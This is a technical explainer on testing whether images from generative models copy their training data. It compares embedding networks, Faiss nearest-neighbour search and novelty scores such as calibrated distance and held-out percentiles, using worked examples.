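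Recent tests give conflicting results on whether networks trained with captions are better or worse than DINO's successors. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues photographed 1,000 objects that could not have appeared online before 2014 and mixed the pictures with 99 million Flickr photographs collected that year, so none of those could show the same objects. SigLIP 2, a newer image-text network from Google, scored 20.8 out of 100 for mean average precision, compared with 15.3 for DINOv2 and 9.4 for the best version of OpenAI's CLIP.

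*DINOv3* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on landmarks, museum artworks and street views, where most image-text networks were far behind DINOv3. On the artworks, DINOv3 beat the next best network, DINOv2, by 10.8 points.

Subject matter could explain much of the conflict. Even in the Flickr test, DINOv2 beat the original SigLIP on architecture and sculptures. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues suggest this is because DINOv2's training data included landmarks and artworks. Someone testing generated images of living rooms should probably give more weight to the Flickr test, which covers a wider range of objects.

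In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) ran a smaller test on a subject that suits DINO, using 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, many of them nearly identical. DINOv3 ranked the right statue first for 94.4% of the photographs, DINOv2 for 93.1%, SigLIP 2 for 91.2% and CLIP for 82.9%. Three networks trained to predict hidden parts of pictures were right for only 47% to 56%, so a tester should avoid using such networks without further training.

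A network that is good at finding the right neighbour may still fail to detect when there isn't one. Another of Kargın's experiments tested this, which makes it closer to a novelty test. Kargın removed every photograph of a statue from the collection and then searched for that statue, so the correct answer was "no match". With a similarity cut-off that accepted 90% of the statues still in the collection, DINOv3 wrongly accepted 21.6% of the missing ones, DINOv2 38.3% and CLIP 67.4%. Using the gap between the best and second-best statue instead reduced these errors to 7.7%, 19.6% and 59.1%.

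These tests measure how well a model recognises the same object in different photographs, which a copy detector should treat as different images, so they don't show that DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 would beat SSCD at finding copies. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested models on edited copies, using 98,985 product pictures. With a cut-off that allowed one false match in 10 million pairs, SSCD found 71.2% of the copies, a small version of DINOv2 found 61.2%, and the winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest found 75.5%.

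The gap was much wider on DISC2021 images, where SSCD scored 0.795 and DINOv2 0.444 on the pooled-ranking measure. The paper warns that this result exaggerates the advantage SSCD would have on other images, because the edits in DISC2021 come from the same software used in training the copy detectors.

### Detectors trained on generated copies

SSCD was trained on edits that people make with software, but a diffusion model may redraw a sofa with a different arm or a new fold in the fabric. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, trained a detector called PDF-Embedding on such cases. They found user prompts that resembled the titles of LAION images, generated pictures from them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and paired each picture with the matching LAION image. Ten trained raters scored 40,000 pairs from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication).

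PDF-Embedding produces six embeddings for each picture, one for each level of the scale. To compare two pictures, it computes the cosine similarity between their embeddings at each level and predicts the level with the highest similarity. For example, if the similarities for levels 0 to 5 were 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, the pair would get a 3. During training, if people rated a pair 3, levels 2 and 4 also get some credit, because neighbouring ratings are hard to tell apart. "PDF" stands for probability density function, the curve that spreads this credit.

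On 4,000 pairs kept out of training, PDF-Embedding's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, compared with 0.39 for DINOv2, 0.37 for CLIP and 0.29 for SSCD. PDF-Embedding had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of pairs, rated by the same people. Wang and colleagues also tested it on 100 complete copies from each of several other generators. It gave average similarities of about 0.8, while SSCD gave 0.30 or below. However, the test included no uncopied pairs, so a program that called everything a copy would have got a perfect score.

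SSCD's low scores also reflect a difference in what counts as a copy. Wang and colleagues show four pairs that were rated as total replication but to which SSCD gave similarities of 0.04 to 0.16. Their detector matched a full-length picture of the film character Groot with one of only his face, and matched Moai statues with an original in which the statues are in different positions. Some people would call these copies, but they only loosely fit the 2022 definition, in which an object appears "identically" in a training image.

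This broader standard helps explain why Wang and colleagues report much higher replication rates than the 1.88% from the earlier SSCD search. They compared the outputs of six generators with 12 million LAION images and counted predictions of 4 or 5 as replication. The rates ranged from 10.9% for SDXL, an open model, to 20.2% for Midjourney. Their examples of errors include pairs that share only grass, a helmet or a portrait style, so the percentages are best read as rates of flagged images.

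PDF-Embedding is worth trying as a second check on likely copies, though Wang, Sun and colleagues (*PDF Embedding*, 2024) release the trained models only for non-commercial use. It doesn't solve the problem of partial copying. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) found that both PDF-Embedding and SSCD gave widely varying scores to images that reused a quarter or half of another picture.

### Which embedding to use

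SSCD is a sensible first choice for finding copies, with a closer comparison of the best candidates afterwards. For measuring how much an image differs from the corpus, DINOv3 suits artworks, buildings and sculptures, and SigLIP 2 is probably better for a broad mix of objects. The original CLIP is now useful mainly for comparing results with older papers.

There is a good case for reporting two scores, one from a copy-detection embedding such as SSCD and one from a general network such as SigLIP 2, because together they can separate cases that either alone would confuse. If the generated living room is far from everything under SSCD but has close neighbours under SigLIP 2, it is probably an ordinary living room with no obvious single source, although a redrawn or partly copied sofa is still possible. If it has a close match under both, someone should check for a copy. A close match under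 SSCD alone may come from a shared template, a plain texture, or a copied piece in an otherwise different scene. If the image is far from everything under both, the two scores together support the claim that it is unlike the corpus more strongly than either would alone.

The tester should choose both networks before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily report only the one that made the generator look more original. Averaging the two scores would hide any disagreement between the networks, and their distances aren't on a common scale.

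## Building the index and running the search

Once every image has an embedding, a tester can calculate which images are its nearest neighbours. Suppose the tester has 10,000 generated images, including the living room, and 10 million images drawn at random from a corpus of 2 billion. Each image has an SSCD embedding of 512 numbers. This example is invented, and its memory and time figures are calculated.

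### What a flat index does

A flat index is a stored list of the embeddings, unchanged. For each query, the program computes the distance to every entry and keeps the smallest ones, so it can't miss the nearest neighbour. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss Library*, describe Faiss, free software from Meta that does this and offers many faster, less exact kinds of search. In outline, the program is:

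```
normalize_L2(queries)              # scale each embedding to length 1
index = IndexFlatL2(512)           # make an empty flat index

for each block of corpus embeddings:
    normalize_L2(block)
    index.add(block)               # store the block

squared, positions = index.search(queries, 64)
distances = sqrt(squared)
```

The search returns the 64 nearest corpus images and their distances for each generated image. One neighbour would be too few because near-duplicates can fill the first several places and some novelty scores use later neighbours. Saving all 64 for every query takes about 8 MB.

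Faiss numbers entries in the order they were added, so the tester needs a separate list that links each number to an image. The Faiss documentation warns that removing an entry from a flat index shifts the numbers after it. Saved results that use those numbers would then point to the wrong images.

### Squared distance and cosine similarity

The squared L2 distance between a query *q* and a corpus embedding *x* is the sum of (qᵢ − xᵢ)² over all 512 positions. Multiplying out the brackets gives

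‖q − x‖² = Σqᵢ² + Σxᵢ² − 2Σqᵢxᵢ.

The first two sums are the squared lengths of the embeddings, which are both 1 after scaling. The third sum is the cosine similarity, since the lengths that would normally divide it are also 1. Therefore

‖q − x‖² = 2 − 2 cos(q, x).

The distance always falls as the cosine rises, which is why both measures rank scaled embeddings the same way.

| Cosine similarity | Squared L2 distance | L2 distance |
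|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Aubin and colleagues plotted each MONET image's SSCD similarity to its nearest neighbour. Many of the values were below about 0.5, which corresponds to a distance above 1, and these neighbours were distinct pictures. A long tail of near-duplicates had similarities approaching 1.

Without scaling, L2 distance and cosine similarity can give different orders. In the two-dimensional example, image A was nearest by L2 distance and image B by cosine similarity.

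The square root in the last line of the program is easy to forget, because the documentation of the search command calls its output "pairwise distances". But Faiss' *File MetricType.h*, the documentation page on distance measures, defines the L2 setting as "squared L2 search". Leaving out the root doesn't change which image is nearest, but it spoils most of what a tester does next:

- A cut-off of 0.71, meant to accept cosines above 0.75, would accept everything above about 0.65.
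- If one neighbour is half as far away as another, the ratio of their distances would come out as 0.25 instead of 0.5.
- Averages would give too much weight to the most distant images.

The measured distance between an exact copy and its original may also be slightly above zero. For large batches of queries, Faiss computes the squared distance as ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, which subtracts nearly equal numbers when two embeddings are almost identical. If the true distance is zero, a rounding error of one ten-millionth in the squared distance produces a distance of about 0.0003.

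### Memory and time

Faiss stores each number in 4 bytes, so a flat index takes images × dimensions × 4 bytes.

| Corpus, with 512 numbers per image | Images | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The 10-million-image sample | 10 million | 20 GB |
| MONET | 103.8 million | 213 GB |
| English part of LAION-5B | 2.1 billion | 4.3 TB |

The sample would fit in a well-equipped desktop computer and MONET in a large server. Few single machines have 4.3 TB of memory.

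Finding the nearest neighbours of 10,000 generated images in the sample means computing 100 billion distances. Each distance takes about 512 multiplications and 512 additions, so the whole search takes about 102 trillion operations. Douze and colleagues give the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU, as 19.5 trillion operations a second at this precision. At that speed, the search would take at least 5 seconds on one A100, and longer in practice because the program also has to move data and sort the results.

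Ordinary processors are slower but still practical. *SweepANN* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exact flat search of 10 million 768-number embeddings of drug-like molecules took 141 milliseconds per query with 24 processor threads. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take 23.5 minutes, or about 16 minutes with 512-number embeddings if search time is proportional to embedding length. Searching for 64 neighbours might be faster still, because the timed search kept 100,000 per query.

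Submitting the queries in large batches speeds up the search, because the program reads each stored embedding once for many queries. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, on one GPU with 100 million compressed embeddings, throughput rose from 18 to 453 queries a second when they sent 64 queries at a time.

A program can search a corpus exactly even if the corpus is too large for memory. It loads one block of embeddings, compares it with all the queries, keeps the best 64 matches so far for each query, and moves on to the next block. For 2.1 billion embeddings and 10,000 queries, the arithmetic would take at least 18 minutes on an A100. Reading the 4.3 TB of embeddings from a disk at 2 GB a second would take another 36 minutes if the two steps didn't overlap. That is reasonable for one batch, but far too slow for checking each new image as it arrives.

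### Searching only some clusters

An inverted file saves time by skipping most of the corpus. Before any search, a program sorts the embeddings into clusters using k-means, which repeatedly assigns each embedding to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members. To answer a query, the program finds the closest centres and computes distances only to the embeddings in those clusters. The program can also save memory by keeping the clusters on disk and loading only the ones it needs.

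With *N* embeddings in *C* equal clusters, of which the program searches *P*, the number of distances per query is

C + P × N/C.

Searching 512 of 16,384 clusters in an index of 10 million embeddings requires about 329,000 distance calculations, or 3% of what a flat index needs. With these settings, Zhang and colleagues found 99% of each query's 100 nearest neighbours, a share called recall. Their search took 10.6 milliseconds per query with 64 threads, compared with about 170 milliseconds when it covered every cluster. When they searched only 64 clusters, recall fell to about 91%.

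A missed neighbour can raise the novelty score but never lower it, and the same is true of an image missing from the corpus. Suppose the generated living room is at a distance of 0.30 from a shop's photograph, but the photograph is in a cluster whose centre is the tenth closest to the query. A program that searches only the eight closest clusters will miss the photograph and might return a different living room at 0.85.

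The search is less likely to miss close copies than loose matches. If a generated image is at distance *d* from its source, the centre of the source's cluster is at most 2*d* farther from the generated image than the nearest centre is. For a nearly exact copy, *d* is small, so the source's cluster is almost certain to be among the first few searched. An inverted file is therefore more reliable for finding such copies than for measuring how unusual an image is.

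### Compressing the embeddings

Product quantisation saves memory by storing an approximation of each embedding. For example, a program could cut each embedding's 512 numbers into 64 pieces of 8 and use k-means to find 256 typical patterns for each piece. For each piece, it then stores only the number of the closest pattern, which takes one byte. This shrinks each embedding from 2,048 bytes to 64, and reduces the storage for 2.1 billion embeddings from 4.3 TB to about 134 GB.

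The search compares the full query with an embedding rebuilt from these patterns, which makes small distances hard to distinguish. If the rebuilt embedding is 0.40 from the original, a generated image with exactly the same embedding as its source gets a distance of 0.40 instead of 0. An image at a true distance of 0.10 typically gets about √(0.40² + 0.10²) = 0.41, so the tester can hardly tell an exact copy from an edited one.

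Compression tends to shrink the measured distance between unrelated images. Each pattern is the average of a group of pieces, and a point's squared distance to the average of a group is smaller than its average squared distance to the members. With the same compression error of 0.40, unrelated images at a true distance of 1.20 would have a measured distance of about √(1.20² − 0.40²) = 1.13. Copies therefore look more novel than they are and unrelated images slightly less, which narrows the gap between them.

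Milder compression does much less damage. Zhang and colleagues stored 500 million molecule embeddings at about one byte per number, which took 387 GB across four GPUs, and compared every query with all of them. Once the data was loaded, 26,562 queries took 61 seconds. The program returned 500,000 matches per query, which always included all 100,000 true nearest neighbours. Recomputing the distances for these matches with the full embeddings would therefore find the true nearest neighbour every time. At one byte per number, 2.1 billion embeddings of 512 numbers would take about 1.1 TB.

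### Checking an approximate index

A tester can measure these errors by comparing the approximate index with an exact search on a small set of queries:

1. Draw a few hundred generated images at random, say 500.
2. Find the true nearest neighbour of each with an exact search, reading the corpus in blocks if necessary.
3. Ask the approximate index for a shortlist of 100 candidates per image, and count how often it contains the true neighbour.
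4. Recompute the distance to every candidate with the full embeddings, and compare the smallest result with the true distance.

If the shortlist contains the true neighbour for 475 of the 500 images, recall is 95%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. The name for this measure in papers is 1-recall@100. Step 4 belongs in the full search too, where it would require reading about 2 GB of embeddings from disk for 10,000 images. It removes the compression error for every candidate on the shortlist. The remaining error comes from neighbours missing from the shortlist, so it can only make the nearest distance too large.

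The tester should report the errors in distance as well as the recall, because recall counts every miss equally. A miss that changes the nearest distance from 0.71 to 0.72 hardly matters, while one that changes it from 0.10 to 0.80 hides a probable copy. Recall on a random sample is also weak evidence that the search finds copies. If close matches were as rare as the 1.88% that Somepalli and colleagues found in 2022, a sample of 500 images would include only nine or ten.

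The queries in this check should be generated images, because recall may be higher on photographs from the corpus. Generated images can lie in sparse regions between clusters, where an inverted file is more likely to miss a neighbour. Douze and colleagues drew the queries and stored embeddings for their benchmarks from the same source, and they do not cover other kinds of query. The tests by Zhang and colleagues are a little closer to searching with generated images, since their queries describe protein binding sites and the stored embeddings describe molecules.

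### Recall in recent tests

In an example from the Faiss documentation, accepting a wrong result 10% of the time makes a search ten times faster or cuts its memory use to a tenth. Two papers from 2026 report measurements, all for embeddings of 768 numbers. Cherukuru, Rehme and colleagues (2026) searched embeddings of weather maps in *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data*. The other rows come from Zhang and colleagues.

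| Embeddings searched | Method | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Inverted file, 64 of 16,384 clusters | About 91% of the nearest 100 |
| 10 million | Inverted file, 512 of 16,384 clusters | 99% of the nearest 100 |
| 10 million | Product quantisation to 48 bytes, every cluster searched | About 78.5% of the nearest 100,000 |
| 25 million | One bit per number | 75.7% of the nearest 100,000 |
| 25 million | One bit per number, then exact distances for 400,000 candidates | 99.56% of the nearest 100,000 |
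| 23.55 million | Inverted file with product quantisation | Above 92% of the nearest 10 |

The search with 48-byte codes covered every cluster but still missed more than a fifth of the neighbours, so compression alone caused the loss. The one-bit codes were even coarser, but recomputing exact distances for the shortlist recovered almost all the neighbours. Recomputing therefore matters more than the choice of code, provided the shortlist is long enough.

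Cherukuru and colleagues needed about 3 GB of memory for embeddings that would take 72 GB uncompressed, and a search took less than a tenth of a second on average. They consider recall above roughly 90% acceptable for exploring weather data, but 90% is rather low for a novelty test. If the index missed the nearest neighbour for 10% of the 10,000 generated images, 1,000 images would get too high a novelty score.

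None of these figures is the recall of the single nearest neighbour, which matters most for a novelty score and may be higher or lower than the recall of a longer list. They can help the tester choose settings to try, but the tester still has to run the check.

### A sample or the whole corpus

For finding the source of one suspicious picture, an approximate search of the whole corpus is better than an exact search of a sample. The 10-million-image sample has only a 1 in 200 chance of containing the source, so an exact search of it will usually fail. An approximate index over all 2 billion images with 90% recall would find the source nine times out of ten.

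Search time also grows more slowly with corpus size for approximate indexes than for flat ones. Douze and colleagues tested inverted files, tuned to find the nearest neighbour 90% of the time, on up to a billion embeddings. Search time grew roughly as the number of embeddings to the power 0.34. At that rate, a corpus 200 times larger would take about 6 times as long to search, while a flat search would take 200 times as long.

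A flat index over a sample is the better choice for comparing groups of images, such as the outputs of two generators, or generated images and a held-out baseline. It compares both groups with the same sample and finds each image's true nearest neighbours in it. An approximate index might have a recall of 97% for real photographs and 90% for generated images, and the generated images would then look more novel partly because the index missed more of their neighbours.

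The flat index also needs no preparation. Zhang and colleagues took more than four hours to build each inverted file for 10 million embeddings, mostly because of k-means. Based on their measured search times, an inverted file would save only about 27 minutes over the flat index on a single batch of 10,000 queries. A lighter k-means run on another machine took 17 minutes and gave similar accuracy, so an inverted file might just save enough time on the first batch to make up for the time spent building it.

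A tester who has all 2 billion embeddings and only one batch of queries should consider searching the whole corpus exactly, block by block. This might take a few hours, but it avoids building and checking an approximate index. Getting the embeddings will be much harder for most testers, since it means downloading 2 billion images, many of which are no longer online, and running each one through the network.

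## Turning distances into a novelty score

The search returns 64 distances for each generated image, and a novelty score reduces them to one number. Each score below corrects a fault in a simpler one, but most introduce a new one. Four hypothetical images serve as test cases. The distances are L2 distances between unit-length SSCD embeddings.

| Generated image | What the tester should find | Nearest distance | Mean distance to the nearest 50 |
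|---|---|---|---|
| Beach under a clear sky | Original, but similar to many photographs | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Living room | Copied from a shop's photograph | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Film poster | Copied, with 50 near-duplicates in the index | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Glass machine covered in moss | Unlike anything in the index | 1.05 | 1.10 |

### The nearest distance

The simplest novelty score is the distance to the nearest neighbour. It ranks the four images sensibly, with the poster as the least novel and the machine as the most. It is harder to decide how small a distance must be to suggest copying. A cut-off of 0.71, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75, flags both copies. It also flags the beach, because clear skies look much alike.

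Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, ran into this problem on a large scale. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small pictures. They then generated 65,536 images with each model, just over a million in all, and looked for copies by comparing pixels. Their distance between pictures *a* and *b* is

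√( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d ),

where *d* is the number of pixel values and the result lies between 0 and 1. They tried a cut-off of 0.05, which they describe as highly restrictive. It corresponds to a typical difference of about 13 steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. Nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes that the models had not copied.

For a detailed photograph, a distance of 0.05 would be strong evidence of copying. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it about 0.02 from the original on average, and a portrait that Stable Diffusion had reproduced almost exactly was 0.031 from the original. But a plain blue picture can be within 0.05 of dozens of others by chance. In one of the paper's examples, a generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as close to many others. In another, a copied picture was 0.07 from its source, while almost all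 other training images were more than 0.2 away. Any single cut-off that flags the copied picture would also flag the sky.

Nasr and colleagues also tried CLIP embeddings and SSIM, which measures similarity in local brightness, contrast and structure, but neither reliably identified the copies. This should be less of a problem with SSCD, because its training pushes unrelated images apart, but its high scores for charts that share a template suggest that the problem remains.

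With the larger pictures from Stable Diffusion, false matches were usually between pictures that shared a grey background. The researchers therefore cut each picture into 16 square tiles and used the largest distance between tiles in the same position, so two pictures counted as close only if every part was close. This measure would miss a living room in which only the sofa was copied. The smallest tile distance could find the sofa if it stayed in the same place, but would also match any two rooms with a patch of white wall in the same position.

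### The mean distance to several neighbours

A tester can average the distances to the *k* nearest corpus images, so that the score depends less on a single chance neighbour:

mean distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest image, *d*₂ to the second nearest, and so on. Nasr and colleagues used this score, with CLIP embeddings and *k* = 1,000, to find the most unusual images in a training set.

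The mean distance suits that purpose better than finding copies. In the table, the copied living room has a mean distance of 0.80 and the original beach 0.75, so the copy appears more novel. One close match among 50 neighbours hardly changes the average. If the nearest image is at 0.10 and the other 49 are at 0.90, the mean is 0.88.

The choice of *k* also affects what the score measures. If the index holds only 20 pictures of moss-covered machines, a mean over 10 neighbours can compare a new one with other moss-covered machines, while a mean over 1,000 mostly compares it with other subjects. A tester who wants to know whether an image is unlike everything in the corpus should probably use a small *k*, such as 10, and check whether the ranking changes much at 50.

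### Calibrated distance

To find copies among the skies, Nasr and colleagues asked whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the other nearby ones. They divided the nearest distance by half the mean distance to the 50 nearest images:

calibrated distance = d₁ / (0.5 × mean of d₁, …, d₅₀).

The factor of 0.5 makes 1 a natural cut-off. Below 1, the nearest image is less than half as far away as the average neighbour. For two of the invented images:

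- **Beach:** 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.75) = 1.6
- **Living room:** 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.80) = 0.75

The formula therefore separates the two images that a cut-off of 0.71 on the raw distance grouped together. It would also separate the two CIFAR-10 examples. If the 50 training images nearest to the copied picture were 0.20 away on average, its calibrated distance would be 0.70. If the average for the sky were 0.065, its calibrated distance would be 1.85.

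With this method, Nasr and colleagues found copies of 1,280 different CIFAR-10 images, or 2.5% of the dataset. This is the share of training images found in the outputs, not the share of outputs that were copies. They found one such training image for every 819 generated images, but some were copied more than once and the researchers counted only the first copy of each. They report that the results were not sensitive to the factor or the number of neighbours.

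The paper is not entirely clear about which image's neighbours belong in the average. Its illustration shows distances measured from the generated image, as in the formula above, but the explanation beside the formula refers to the neighbours of the training image. The choice hardly matters for a close copy, because the copy and its source are at almost the same point.

Calibrated distance is a poor measure of how unusual an image is. The nearest distance can't be greater than the average, so the score can't exceed 2, and a score near 2 means only that all the neighbours are about equally far away. The glass machine scores 1.91, but a very ordinary beach would score 1.95 if its nearest neighbour were at 0.40 and the average distance were 0.41.

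### How duplicates hide a copy

The film poster gets 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10) = 2, the highest score possible, although it is the closest copy of the four. All 50 neighbours are versions of the same poster, so none is much closer than the rest.

Only a large number of duplicates can hide a copy this close. The next table assumes that the generated poster is at a distance of 0.10 from every version of the original and 0.80 from all other neighbours.

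| Versions of the poster among the 50 neighbours | Mean distance | Calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 43 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

A looser copy, at 0.30 from each version, would already escape with 21 of them.

This fault matters because models are much more likely to copy images that appear many times in the training data. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training set, though the researchers had deliberately searched heavily duplicated images. The index in the running example holds one image in 200, so a poster would need about 8,600 versions in the full corpus to put 43 in the index, whereas 43 would be enough if the index covered the whole corpus.

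The best remedy is to group near-duplicates among the neighbours and keep only the closest image from each group. If 50 of the poster's 64 saved neighbours are versions of it, 14 other images remain. If those 14 are at a distance of 0.80, dividing the nearest distance by half their average gives 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, which correctly flags the poster. If too few groups remain, the tester can search again for more neighbours.

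Another remedy is to take the comparison images from a separate set. Pizzi and colleagues did this for SSCD with a background set of 1 million images that contained no copies of the ones in the search. They worked with similarities, so they subtracted instead of dividing:

adjusted similarity = s(query, match) − mean of s(query, b₁), s(query, b₂), s(query, b₃),

where *s* is cosine similarity and *b*₁ to *b*₃ are the query's three nearest background images. If these are at 0.75 from the beach and at 0.80 from the living room and the poster, the adjusted similarities are 0.10 for the beach, 0.28 for the living room and 0.32 for the poster. Both copies now stand out.

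The adjustment raised SSCD's pooled-ranking score on DISC2021 from 61.5 to 72.5 out of 100, so calibration still helps after training has spread the embeddings out. Pizzi and colleagues warn that the adjustment may make content similar to the background set harder to detect. A very common poster might appear in a randomly drawn background set, so the tester should check that set for copies of the matched image.

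### Comparing with the training image's own neighbour

An older score asks how close the matched training image is to the rest of the training set. Ren, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Example-Based Image Synthesis via Randomized Patch-Matching*, defined originality as

originality = d(g, t) / d(t, t′),

where *g* is the generated image, *t* is its nearest training image, and *t*′ is the training image nearest to *t*. If the living room is at 0.30 from the shop's photograph, and that photograph is at 0.75 from its own nearest neighbour, the originality is 0.40. Ren and colleagues treated a value of 1 or more as a sign of a new image and a value far below 1 as a sign that the program had added nothing. They measured distances between pixels, using handwritten digits and aligned photographs of faces.

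The "authenticity" test that Alaa and colleagues proposed in 2022 makes the same comparison but gives each image only a yes or no. A generated image passes if it is farther from its nearest training image than that training image is from its own nearest neighbour. The model's score is the share of its images that pass.

Many new photographs would fail a pass mark of 1. A photograph fails if its nearest training image is closer to it than to any other training image, so that the two are each other's nearest neighbours. When points are scattered evenly at random on a flat surface, about 62% belong to such a pair, and the share falls towards 50% as the number of dimensions grows. An ideal generator, whose outputs were as new as fresh photographs, might therefore have an authenticity of only about 50%. Real embeddings aren't evenly scattered, so the tester needs to measure the figure for real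 images instead of assuming it.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for originality than for calibrated distance. If the generated poster is at 0.10 from the original and the original has one near-duplicate at 0.05, the originality is 2 and the copy passes. The score can also become very large. An image at 0.50 from a photograph with a near-duplicate at 0.01 gets an originality of 50, which would badly distort the average that Ren and colleagues report for a whole set. The tester should remove near-duplicates first and report the median.

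*Toward a Neuro-Inspired Creative Decoder* (Das, Quanz and colleagues, 2020) extended the ratio to several neighbours and compared it with human judgements. Nine people labelled about 500 generated images per dataset. With five neighbours, digits they considered novel but not creative averaged 1.29, compared with 1.10 for those they considered neither. For pictures of clothing, the averages were 1.37 and 1.22.

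The averages differ in the expected direction, but the gap is too small for the score to be reliable for single images. When Das and colleagues tried to predict which clothing pictures people would call creative, their best single measure was right 60.7% of the time and a combination of measures 71.0%. Creativity also requires value or meaning, so a score that measures only novelty is unlikely to predict it well.

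### Comparing with held-out images

None of these ratios shows how close a genuinely new picture would come to the corpus. A held-out baseline answers that directly.

*Generative Modeling via Drifting* reports that, in its ImageNet check, generated images had an average similarity of 0.850 to their nearest training image, compared with 0.890 for held-out photographs. It concludes that the model is "firmly in the non-memorizing regime".

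That conclusion is too strong for an average. If the uncopied outputs have an average similarity of 0.850 and exact copies have 1, then copies could make up 27% of all outputs before the average reached 0.890:

0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.850 = 0.890.

If 1% of the outputs were exact copies, or 500 in every 50,000, the average would rise by only 0.0015.

The same test included another generator, SiT-XL/2, at two strengths of guidance, a setting that pushes each image towards the requested class. Its average similarity was 0.845 with weaker guidance and 0.870 with stronger guidance. Stronger guidance alone therefore closed more than half of the gap to the validation photographs. It may make pictures more typical of their class, which would bring them closer to the training set without any copying. Testers should use the guidance that ordinary users get, or report results for several strengths.

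Similarity below the baseline doesn't always mean more originality. Malformed images can also lie far from the training set, and generated images may differ from photographs in embedding space for other reasons.

### From a score to a percentile

A percentile makes better use of the baseline than an average, because it gives each generated image its own result. The procedure is:

1. Choose held-out images with the same mix of subjects as the generated ones, and remove any that are near-duplicates of training images.
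2. Prepare and embed them in the same way, and search the same index.
3. Compute the same novelty score for each.
4. For each generated image, count the held-out images whose score is equal or lower.

With *n* held-out images, of which *m* score as low as the generated image or lower, the percentile is

100 × (m + 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose the tester has 10,000 held-out photographs and 24 of them have a calibrated distance of 0.75 or less. Adding 1 to both counts gives 25/10,001, which puts the living room at percentile 0.25. Only about one new photograph in 400 would come as close to a corpus image, relative to its other neighbours. Adding 1 prevents a percentile of zero, since a sample of 10,000 photographs can't establish that the true rate is zero.

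This partly answers Mukherjee and Chang's objection about chance, because the held-out images show which distances arise without copying. However, a low percentile is not the probability that the living room is original, because that probability also depends on how often the generator copies.

Among 10,000 generated images, about 100 should fall below the 1st percentile of the held-out distances even if the model copies nothing. If 160 do, that is good evidence that the generated and held-out images differ, because chance variation in both sets would rarely move the count by more than about 28. Someone would still have to look at the images, because the count wouldn't show which ones make up the excess of 60 or whether copying caused it.

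The held-out photographs should match the generated images in subject, because images of some subjects are more alike than others. If half the generated images are living rooms but only 2% of the held-out photographs are, ordinary living rooms could look suspicious just because interiors resemble each other. With only 200 held-out interiors, no living room could get a percentile below about 0.5, so a tester who cares about interiors should collect more of them.

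If the training set is secret, photographs taken after the model's release can serve as a baseline, since the model can't have been trained on them. But they may show newer furniture or come from better cameras, so they could be farther from the corpus than older unseen photographs. That would make generated images look less novel by comparison.

### Fixed cut-offs

Many testers use a fixed similarity cut-off because it needs no baseline. For SSCD, 0.75 is a common choice. Aubin and colleagues say SSCD's developers recommend this setting, with a precision of 90% on their benchmark. SSCD's documentation, *sscd copy detection*, gives 0.75 only as an example for one version of the network.

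A search with 90% precision on a benchmark can have much lower precision on generated images, because precision depends on how common copies are. In DISC2021, a fifth of the queries are copies, or 2,000 in every 10,000. If the search finds them all with 90% precision, it also produces about 222 false matches. Suppose that only 1.88% of 10,000 generated images are copies, the share that Somepalli and colleagues flagged in their 2022 search. If the search found all 188 copies and produced the same 222 false matches, its precision would fall to 46%. Missing some of the copies doesn't change this result, as long as the benchmark precision stays at 90%, because the numbers of true and false matches shrink in proportion. A larger index would probably produce more false matches.

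Somepalli and colleagues used a lower cut-off of 0.5 for that search, which catches looser copies but produces more false matches. A picture that draws equally on two unrelated photographs can have a similarity of at most 0.71 to each, so a cut-off of 0.75 would always miss it. A low cut-off works for choosing pictures to inspect, but deleting duplicates without looking at them requires a high one.

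A cut-off also applies only to one version of a network and one way of processing its output. For example, Pizzi and colleagues "whiten" the embeddings in their experiments, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. This changes all the similarities, so a cut-off chosen with whitening may be wrong without it.

A tester can set a cut-off from human work instead of borrowing one. For generated art, this could be the 99th percentile of the similarity between human artworks, but calculating it over all pairs of works would make the cut-off far too low. Suppose the tester has 1,000 unrelated human artworks. By definition, 1% of the pairs exceed the cut-off, so a new, uncopied picture compared with all 1,000 works would exceed it about 10 times on average, and nearly every picture would be flagged.

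The correct method is to measure how similar each of the 1,000 human artworks is to its nearest neighbour among the others, and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of those values. About 1% of new human works would then exceed it. This is the same as flagging generated images whose nearest-neighbour distance falls below the 1st percentile of a held-out baseline, except that it uses similarity instead of distance. Human artists copy each other too, so the tester should inspect the closest human pairs before treating their similarity as acceptable.

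### Density as an alternative

Instead of choosing a number of neighbours, a tester can estimate how densely the corpus fills the region around a generated image. A low density then counts as novelty. One method gives each corpus image a weight that falls with distance and averages the weights:

density = (1/N) × Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²),

where *N* is the number of corpus images and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls. The full formula also has a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Ren and colleagues used this kind of estimate on small patches of each picture.

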